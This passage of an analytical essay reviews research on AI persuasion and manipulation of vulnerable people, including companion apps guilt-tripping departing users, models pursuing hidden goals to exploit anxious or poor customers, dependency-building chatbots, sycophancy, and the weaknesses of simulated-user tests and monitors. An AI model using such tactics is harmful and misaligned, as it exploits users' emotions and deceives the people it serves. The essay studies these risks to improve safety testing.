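Even a causal link of this kind would be little evidence about timing, because Shang and colleagues define psychological factors as relatively stable and persistent characteristics. Their review therefore applies more to a woman who has been lonely for years than to a man whose wife died last month. To show that a bereavement, divorce or redundancy raises the risk of being defrauded, researchers would have to follow the same people from before the event until after it, because comparing lonely people with sociable ones can't isolate the effect of the event, however large the sample.

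The review also found no consensus on how mental and physical health affect fraud, and no evidence that older adults are over-represented among online fraud victims. But it cites British figures in which victims over 55 lost nearly twice as much per online fraud as the youngest. Age may therefore affect L, the size of the loss, more than the chance of yielding.

### A chatbot that reads heart rate

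Even if people's states matter a great deal, a persuader who can't detect them has to send messages without regard to them. *Sensed but Not Told* describes an attempt to give a chatbot that ability. Researchers at Adelaide University had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and eye cameras. Each person held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the person had chosen from a list on subjects such as education and the cost of living. In two of the conversations, the software gave the chatbot data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. The participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

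People moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). On average, sensing added 0.57 points of movement on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 1.07. Before they knew about the sensors, participants also rated the sensing chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive.

The researchers changed two things at once, so this apparently large advantage is hard to attribute to the body signals alone. With sensing on, the chatbot received the signals and an instruction to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt to it. With sensing off, it got neither. An instruction to pay attention to someone's feelings might make a chatbot more persuasive even without any data.

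The researchers did separate the signal from the instruction in a preliminary test, but only to see how each affected the text. Four judges looked for signs that replies had adapted to the speaker's emotion. They found such signs in 251 of 252 judgements when the chatbot had both the signal and the instruction, 38 when it had only the instruction, 7 when it had only the signal, and 18 when it had neither. The signal clearly changed what the chatbot wrote once it had been told to use it. The test doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly, or that the adaptation persuaded anyone. A useful control would be to give the chatbot the same instruction with somebody else's heart rate. If people were persuaded just as much, the effect would not depend on accurate sensing.

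The effect may have a more ordinary explanation, because the transcripts show that the chatbot asserted more and asked fewer questions with sensing on. In that condition, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. A developer could produce the same change with a one-line prompt, and a judge could see it in the text. If assertiveness produced the effect, the experiment would be evidence for scoring conversations.

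The statistics are also fragile, because the 93 conversations come from only 24 people and each was about a different topic. Most of the participants were probably familiar with university experiments, and as far as anyone knows, none was in particular distress. The experiment makes it plausible that a chatbot could exploit a person's state, and it is worth repeating with the missing control.

Most persuaders won't need a headset to learn how people feel, because people tell chatbots. Jiang and colleagues' customer service models already pushed a company's option harder on customers who wrote that they were anxious or short of money.

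### Messages sent at goodbye

Companion apps can easily tell when some users are about to leave, because those users say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how the apps respond. They had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye. The apps answered 37% of the 1,200 goodbyes with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving early or hinting at something they were about to miss.

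In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People who have said goodbye presumably do very little afterwards if nobody tries to stop them, so the multiple is less alarming than it sounds. People who stayed did so out of anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment. In the last experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and to speak badly of it.

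De Freitas and colleagues stress that the timing is strategic, and it obviously is. But their experiments compare different replies to a goodbye, which shows that wording matters at that moment. They would also have to test the same guilt trip in the middle of a conversation to find out how much the timing adds to its effect.

Saying "one more thing" is usually harmless, but when someone is trying to leave, it can pressure them to stay. A judge has to see the previous message to tell the difference, so scoring whole conversations handles this kind of timing fairly well. But even a full transcript may not show what happened to the person that morning.

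Some users see these messages more often than others, which a transcript doesn't reveal. De Freitas and colleagues searched real conversations for farewells and found them in 23% of those with an older chatbot, Cleverbot, and about 12% of those with two newer companions. If the 37% figure applied to all these farewells, between 4% and 9% of conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. But more than half of the longest conversations contained a farewell. This is partly because a longer conversation has more places for the word "bye" to appear. Still, the most absorbed users seem to give the apps the most chances to keep them from leaving. If they also find it hardest to leave, the users who see these messages most often will be the most likely to yield to them, and a panel of casual users will underestimate the effect.

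### Four weeks with a companion

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) argues that influence accumulates over time and can increase with repeated exposure, so automated tests of a model's output can't measure it. Gausen works at AISI, which ran the largest experiment supporting this claim.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 UK adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted one open model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned people to a version, to conversations about either personal and emotional matters or politics, and to a model that did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a separate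 trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment grew over time. People's sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, slightly faster with the warmer versions, although most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. They also felt less and less understood.

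People who discussed personal matters also felt more comfortable sharing information about themselves than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth. This could matter for manipulation even if attachment doesn't, because people who share more give a model more information to exploit.

A one-session test of these models would have overstated the lasting appeal of the warm versions almost threefold and missed most of the growth in attachment and openness. A company that trains its models on first impressions has the same problem.

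Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning they came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one. The tests were one-sided, and the result (p = 0.025) would be borderline in a two-sided test.

The comparison between a month of contact and a single conversation is weaker than the rest. After four weeks, people who had talked with warm versions of the chatbot were 5.8 points keener on future AI companionship than those who had talked with cold ones. In the single-conversation trial, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, which could be chance. But Kirk and colleagues didn't assign people to the two trials at random, and the daily users had talked to the chatbot much more recently, so fresher memories could explain some of the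 contrast.

Letting the model remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, even though participants clearly noticed that it did. This counts against the popular explanation that long contact might be dangerous because the model remembers earlier conversations, and it fits the weak results for personal data in the political experiments.

The study also did not test manipulation. Feeling sad when a conversation ends is very different from handing over money, and nobody asked these participants to act against their interests. The seven-day romance-baiting study did end with a request, but it had no first-day comparison. Attachment plausibly leads to compliance, and syndicates act as though it does, but neither experiment tested this.

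### Eight weeks of covert argument

The strongest evidence against a gradual build-up comes from a field experiment on political views. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports the experiment, which Kalla ran with Velez and Nikolovski on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

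Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This is evidence against the view that steady covert pressure transforms opinions. It also shows a problem with message scores, since a tester who measured one open conversation and treated the result as the effect of ordinary use would have overestimated that effect by a factor of ten or more. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through a political argument.

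The experiment isn't a clean test of repetition, however, because the two treatments differed in how openly the chatbot argued and how much of the conversation was about the policy, as well as in length. A direct test would compare the effect of one openly persuasive conversation with that of eight.

A rough calculation shows what steady accumulation would look like. Suppose each contact moves opinion by *e*, and a share *s* of its effect is left when the next one arrives. After *n* contacts, the total is

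E = e × (1 − sⁿ) / (1 − s)

Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the effect fades at a constant rate to 40% after 30 days, about 81% is left after a week, and eight weekly contacts add up to 4.3 times the effect of one. For the covert chatbot's total effect to be 0.034 standard deviations, each week's arguments would need to have had about one forty-fifth the effect of the open conversation. Either the subject rarely came up, or passing remarks persuade very little, or later arguments add much less than the first.

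The same persistence figures also weaken the case that timing matters. If two-fifths of the effect of a single conversation lasts a month, one contact can have a considerable effect without any follow-up.

Repeated contact could still matter even if nothing builds up from one conversation to the next, because it covers more days. Suppose a person is unusually easy to exploit on one day in 30. A single message has about a 3% chance of arriving on such a day. A chatbot that talks to the person every weekday for four weeks has a 49% chance of talking to them on at least one such day, even if it can't detect when they are vulnerable. The true figure would be lower, because bad days tend to cluster. Some people already use AI this often. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, 4% of participants said they had used it every day for companionship, social interaction or emotional support.

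Whether those bad days matter depends on what the persuader wants. The covert chatbot had eight weeks to catch its users at a weak moment and still barely changed their political opinions, so such moments are probably either rare or unimportant for political persuasion. An opinion someone adopts in anger can also fade by the following week. But a fraudster needs only one bank transfer, which is much harder to reverse than an opinion.

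## Whether these factors can be tested at acceptable cost and risk

Researchers cannot ethically send a fraudster's pitch to a few thousand recently widowed people and count how many hand over their savings. Even a harmless version would be slow and expensive, because they would have to recruit people in the middle of a bad week. A company that must decide within weeks whether to release a model may therefore have only a message score, which is a rough measure but usually better than none.

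The objection holds for that experiment, but testers can study parts of the problem more cheaply and safely. Gausen ranks five methods from cheapest to most expensive: checking whether a model refuses requests to influence people, letting it talk to simulated users, having experts try to provoke bad behaviour, analysing logs of real use, and running randomised trials with people. Testers mostly rely on the first two because they can be repeated for every new model. It would make sense to use the cheap tests to decide where to use the expensive ones, in a design something like this.

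| Layer | What it estimates | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Text scoring | How often the model attempts manipulation (A) and, roughly, how well it persuades (Y) | Judges or a general panel |
| Rating of fit | Which audiences and occasions suit the message | A few raters who know the audience |
| Experiment | How Y changes with the message, tailoring and mood | Several thousand volunteers |
| Selection test | Whether A is higher with vulnerable users | Simulated users |
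| Monitoring | R, A and a few of the losses in real use | Customers |

These layers all measure L, the size of a loss, poorly. Police and bank fraud records would probably be a better source.

### Cheap screens

A text score is good for finding models that need a closer look, such as Gemini 3 Pro, which had a high rate of attempts on plainly harmful topics.

A reassuring score is weaker evidence, partly because text detectors make more mistakes with vulnerable people. Jiang and colleagues trained a detector and tested it on replies from open models. It missed between 15% and 29% of exploitative replies when the customer had mentioned a vulnerability, such as anxiety or lack of money, and between 8% and 16% when the customer had said the opposite. They suggest this is because a reply that comforts an anxious customer shares most of its words with one that uses the anxiety to sell something.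 These errors would make the score understate manipulation most for a model that mainly manipulates vulnerable people.

Raters can judge which people a message would suit, as they already do for workplace emails when using the NIST Phish Scale. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) compared phishing messages that language models wrote using four increasing amounts of workplace information. Accurate details about a person's role, colleagues and projects could make a message more believable, but a detail that was wrong or didn't belong in that kind of message could reveal that it was phishing. Raters who don't know the workplace would presumably miss these errors.

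The participants knew that the messages were simulated, so we can't use their judgements to estimate how many people would have fallen for one at work. Raters can also consider only the audiences that somebody has thought of, so a team that lists only accountants and nurses will get no warning about people going through a divorce. There seems to be no tested scale for how well a message fits someone's mood.

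### How many people an experiment needs

To learn whether a message works better on people in a particular state, researchers have to vary the message and the state separately. They could randomly assign people to an exciting or a dull version of a game, as Kircanski and colleagues did. They could then randomly show each person a model's pitch or neutral text and count how many agree to a harmless request. Some people could also get a tailored pitch, which would separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of mood.

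The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σ p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the difference that the researchers want to detect, p is the share of a group that complies, and the sum runs over all the groups being compared. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

Suppose that 10% of people comply without the pitch and 15% with it. The two groups contribute 0.09 and 0.1275 to the sum, so

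n = 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.05² = 683

and the study needs 1,366 people, or about 1,400.

Now suppose that the pitch adds 5 points among calm people and 10 among aroused people, and that 10% of both comply without it. The difference to detect is still 5 points, but it is now a difference between two differences, and the random error of all four groups adds up:

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275 + 0.09 + 0.16) / 0.05² = 1,468

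Four equal groups would total about 5,900 people. Adding a tailored pitch for both calm and aroused people would make six groups and bring the total to about 8,800.

Cost is not a good reason for a large AI company to skip this test, at least if it is looking for a difference as big as 5 points. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) recruited 313 Americans through Prolific in two days and paid them $12 an hour. At those rates, recruiting 5,900 people would take between five and six weeks, and paying each of them for half an hour would cost about $35,000 plus fees. The AI Security Institute has already recruited more than ten times that many people for its persuasion experiments.

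Smaller differences are much more expensive to detect. If arousal added 2.5 points to the effect of the pitch instead of 5, the study would need about 22,700 people. A game also doesn't excite everyone who plays it. If it excited 60% of players, about the share that Kircanski and colleagues kept, the 5-point difference would shrink to 3 points across everyone assigned to play. The study would then need about 15,900 people. Dropping the players it didn't excite would save money, but those left might be excitable by nature, which was the problem with the original experiment.

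Akbulut and colleagues had about 1,200 people in each group of their policy experiments. The steered model led the cards by 2.6 points in donations, but the difference was not significant. If the true effect was 2.6 points, they had slightly less than an even chance of detecting it. They would have needed about 2,700 people in each group for an 80% chance.

Even a big enough study can mislead, because winning a few dollars in a game is a poor substitute for falling in love or losing a husband. Finding that mild excitement doesn't change how well a pitch works wouldn't rule out an effect from grief.

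### Subgroups and the most affected people

Reporting only the mean would have made Model B look safer than Model A in the earlier two-model example. Researchers should therefore also report results for subgroups and for the people affected most.

The most affected people are hard to identify because each person either sees the pitch or doesn't, so nobody can observe how much it changed that person's decision. Researchers can collect ratings before and after a conversation, but some people in a control group will also report large changes, through carelessness or second thoughts, so a fair report would compare the largest changes in the two groups. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can use half the data to predict which kinds of people are most susceptible, measure the effect on them in the other half, and then repeat the process with the halves swapped.

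In a study of 5,900 people, the most susceptible 5% would be about 295 people. If half of them saw the pitch, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more in this group. Researchers should choose subgroups beforehand rather than keep looking for one with a striking result. If a pitch affects nobody and they test 20 separate subgroups, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

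Researchers could recruit vulnerable people specifically, but if only 2% of the public qualifies, they would have to screen about 68,000 people to find enough for even the simple two-group comparison. The larger problem is that researchers are limited in what they may do to the people they recruit.

### Consent and realism

Research ethics normally requires people to know what they are agreeing to, but people who know that a chatbot will try to manipulate them may behave differently. Shen and colleagues therefore got an ethics board's approval to conceal the chatbot's aim during the conversation. Participants agreed to the procedure and learned the aim and the study's purpose afterwards. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used a milder deception. It gave some people a false description of the model they were using and corrected it at the end, and the study's ethics board judged that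 this posed no risk of harm.

Akbulut and colleagues used more elaborate cover stories. They told participants they were testing a new investment or health platform, invented charities for them to support, and forbade them to leave the browser window so they couldn't look up the charities. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work. At the end, participants had to watch a video explaining the deception and take a quiz on it. The quiz can show that participants understood the explanation, but not that their opinions returned to what they were before.

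Correcting a false description of a chatbot is easy, but undoing the effects of a month spent confiding in one that was following a plan to win your trust might be much harder.

Akbulut and colleagues say that researchers can't justify causing real harm in an experiment, which is why they used small stakes and imaginary products. Such stand-ins can make people look either too easy or too hard to exploit. Fan and colleagues told participants that no real money would leave their accounts, but asked them to act as if it would. A chatbot then asked some of them for money without naming a cause. Those who agreed to pay and had received no special training offered an average of about $61 out of a possible $100, and it's hard to believe they would have offered that much of their own money. But a pretend payment removes some of the reasons a desperate person might pay, such as the hope of winning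 back what they have already lost.

The most serious loss of realism comes from excluding vulnerable people, as Gressel and colleagues and Sabour and colleagues did. The exclusion was right, but these people may account for a large share of the expected harm. Researchers might instead ask lonely people to do something that would be good for them, such as joining a local club, and compare their response with other people's. That could show whether loneliness makes people easier to influence, but it would not establish that lonely people are easier to steal from.

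Workplace phishing exercises are more realistic because staff don't know which email is the test, but this also means they can't agree to it in advance. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a university where administrators complain that the test emails are too simple. The software engineers respond by training a language model on the staff's correspondence and copying the university's website, and many staff fall for the new emails. This is a better test than the first, but its realism comes from private emails that people wrote for other reasons.

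### What simulated users are good for

Simulated users avoid most of these problems, and they work best when the question is about the model rather than the person. To find out whether a model picks out vulnerable people, a tester needs to see only what the model writes to them, so the simulated person doesn't have to react realistically. From their matched customer messages, Jiang and colleagues calculated

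T = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

where V is the share of replies that exploit what a vulnerable customer has disclosed, and C is the same share for the matching customer who isn't vulnerable. The subscript is 1 when the company has given the model a hidden goal and 0 when it hasn't. If T is positive, the goal makes the model exploit vulnerable customers more than it does the others.

The result can depend heavily on the instructions. When the company's instructions also told the open models to conceal the goal and sound neutral, T for customers short of money stayed at about 10 points. For anxious customers, it fell from 6.7 points to 0.4, which could be chance. A tester who used only anxious customers and instructions to conceal the goal would have cleared these models. The customers also stated their problems plainly, whereas real people may only hint at theirs.

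Testers also have to include enough vulnerable users. If only 2% of users were exploitable, as in one simulation by Williams and colleagues, a random sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of including none.

### How well simulated users imitate people

Simulated users are much less reliable for estimating Y, the chance that a person yields. Fan and colleagues repeated OpenAI's MakeMePay test with people in place of the simulated target. OpenAI had reported success rates of up to 57% with GPT-4o, but only 32.4% of the people in the control group agreed to pay. That group had only about 40 people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to just under 50%. The persuading model's instructions also differed from OpenAI's. The people were spending pretend money, so the gap might have been wider with real money.

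*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Liang Chen, 2026) draws on a record of whether real customers paid, which most studies of simulated users lack. The data come from 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a sample of these conversations, Chen had a language model write the customer's next message. A second model then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

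The simulated messages were 0.09 points too keen for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 points too keen for those who didn't. Among customers who didn't pay, 25% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be bored or impatient. This removed about four-fifths of the overall bias but left most of the gap between buyers and non-buyers. Chen concludes that better prompting can't fix the problem.

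The simulator saw only the conversation so far, whereas a real customer's next message also reflects what that customer is about to do. Even a perfect simulator would therefore sound too keen next to customers who left and too cold next to those who bought, so this gap alone isn't evidence of a fault. Suppose that at some point half the customers are about to buy and sound keen, and the other half are about to leave and sound cold. A perfect simulator would sound keen half the time with each group, which is right for customers as a whole but wrong for either group. The simulator was also too keen overall, which is a fault, and the new prompt seems to have removed most of that excess.

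Other studies also suggest that simulated people are too agreeable. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, gave 12 models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 people, then showed the models the same opinions those people had seen. The models changed their answers more than the people did, and 11 of the 12 were more inclined than the people to move towards the opinions they were shown. How far a person's belief moved was only weakly related to how far the model imitating that person moved. All 12 were open models and some were very small, so leading models might do better.

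*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were more cooperative and more alike than the people, and they objected less often when something went wrong. The paper recommends simulators for quick comparisons between models, as long as researchers check claims about real users with people. Such comparisons would be reliable if every simulation exaggerated compliance by the same factor.

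The error does not seem constant, however. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI agent's success rate on retail tasks changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were also least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. These were shopping tasks, not attempts at manipulation, but the results are a reason not to use simulated users to fill in subgroups that a tester couldn't recruit.

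Some simulations also fix in advance part of what a test would need to measure. Akbulut and colleagues told each simulated participant how much it knew about the subject and how strongly to resist. This is a reasonable way to provoke varied behaviour from the model they were testing, but it couldn't show how resistant real people are. None of these studies tested whether a simulated person who is grieving or infatuated gives in as a real one would, and it's hard to see how anyone could check without data from real people in that state.

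### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, its developer can look for people the panel didn't include. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. Roughly one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, those rates would mean about 300,000 and 76,000 conversations a day, respectively.

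More vulnerable users were more likely to have conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions, and more likely to show signs that this had happened. This is some evidence of the covariance that a panel average leaves out. But one model rated both the user's vulnerability and the potential for harm from the same transcript, so a single misreading could affect both ratings. The AI in these conversations distorted people's beliefs mostly by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, which is different from trying to manipulate them.

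Privacy limits what such a study can find. Sharma and colleagues used a tool that groups similar conversations and summarises them, so that nobody has to read individual chats. They could analyse only single transcripts, so a month of growing attachment would appear as unrelated conversations. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to study longer trends using chats that users had chosen to rate. They could detect actual harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and they regard their counts as a lower bound.

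Fraud is especially hard to monitor this way. Sharma and colleagues filtered out conversations in which users showed malicious intent. This makes sense in a study of harm to users, but a fraudster's victim usually isn't the one using the model. The developer may see the fraudster's requests but not whether the victim lost money. If the developer has published the model's weights, it won't see the requests either, because the fraudster can run the model on a private computer.

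Detectors of rare harms also produce many false alarms. Suppose that one sales push in 100 is exploitative, and that a detector correctly classifies 79% of exploitative pushes and 79% of innocent ones. That was the average accuracy of Jiang and colleagues' detector when given only the reply. Out of 10,000 pushes, it would flag 79 exploitative ones and 2,079 innocent ones. Somebody would then have to read the flagged conversations to tell them apart, which privacy rules are partly meant to prevent.

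User ratings can't substitute for testing these factors, because in Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. Researchers also can't tell from logs what people would have done without the model. A company could find out by releasing the model to a random group of users first, but it would be experimenting on them without their consent.

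A separate tool on the user's side needs less cooperation from the developer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes one that reads a conversation as it happens and warns the user about manipulative tactics. In its experiment, immediate warnings reduced the share of people who followed manipulative recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. The people who recognised the manipulation weren't necessarily the ones who resisted it, so the number of users who report manipulation would be a poor estimate of the number it affects.

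### When a test becomes a training target

A test of whether a model exploits vulnerable people contains most of what someone would need to train a model to do it: descriptions of the people, situations in which to approach them, and a score for success. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with a reward model showed that such a score can be very useful to a persuader. Jiang and colleagues plan to release their 619,600 labelled replies so that others can audit chatbots, but someone could also use the labels to train a model to exploit vulnerable people.

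For now, the weaknesses of simulated users provide some protection against fraudsters who might train models on them. Liang Chen found that 75% of simulated customers were still deliberating after a sales pitch, compared with 45% of real ones. A fraudster who trained a model on these simulated customers would be rewarding pressure that drives many real people away. Better simulators would make safety tests more accurate, but they would also remove this protection. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) warns of a similar risk from its own methods, which can imitate a person's online comments after training on as few as five to ten examples.

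A well-meaning developer can also make a published test unreliable by training a model in a way that raises its score without fixing its behaviour. The added safety examples had this effect in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

Evaluators could publish the design, sample sizes and results of a vulnerability test but keep the user profiles and the scoring model private, and replace them regularly. Outsiders would then be unable to repeat the test exactly, and repeatability is one of the main advantages of message scores. That loss seems acceptable for tests that reward a model for finding and exploiting someone's weakness. Secrecy makes less sense for a simple refusal test, because a fraudster would learn very little from the published details.
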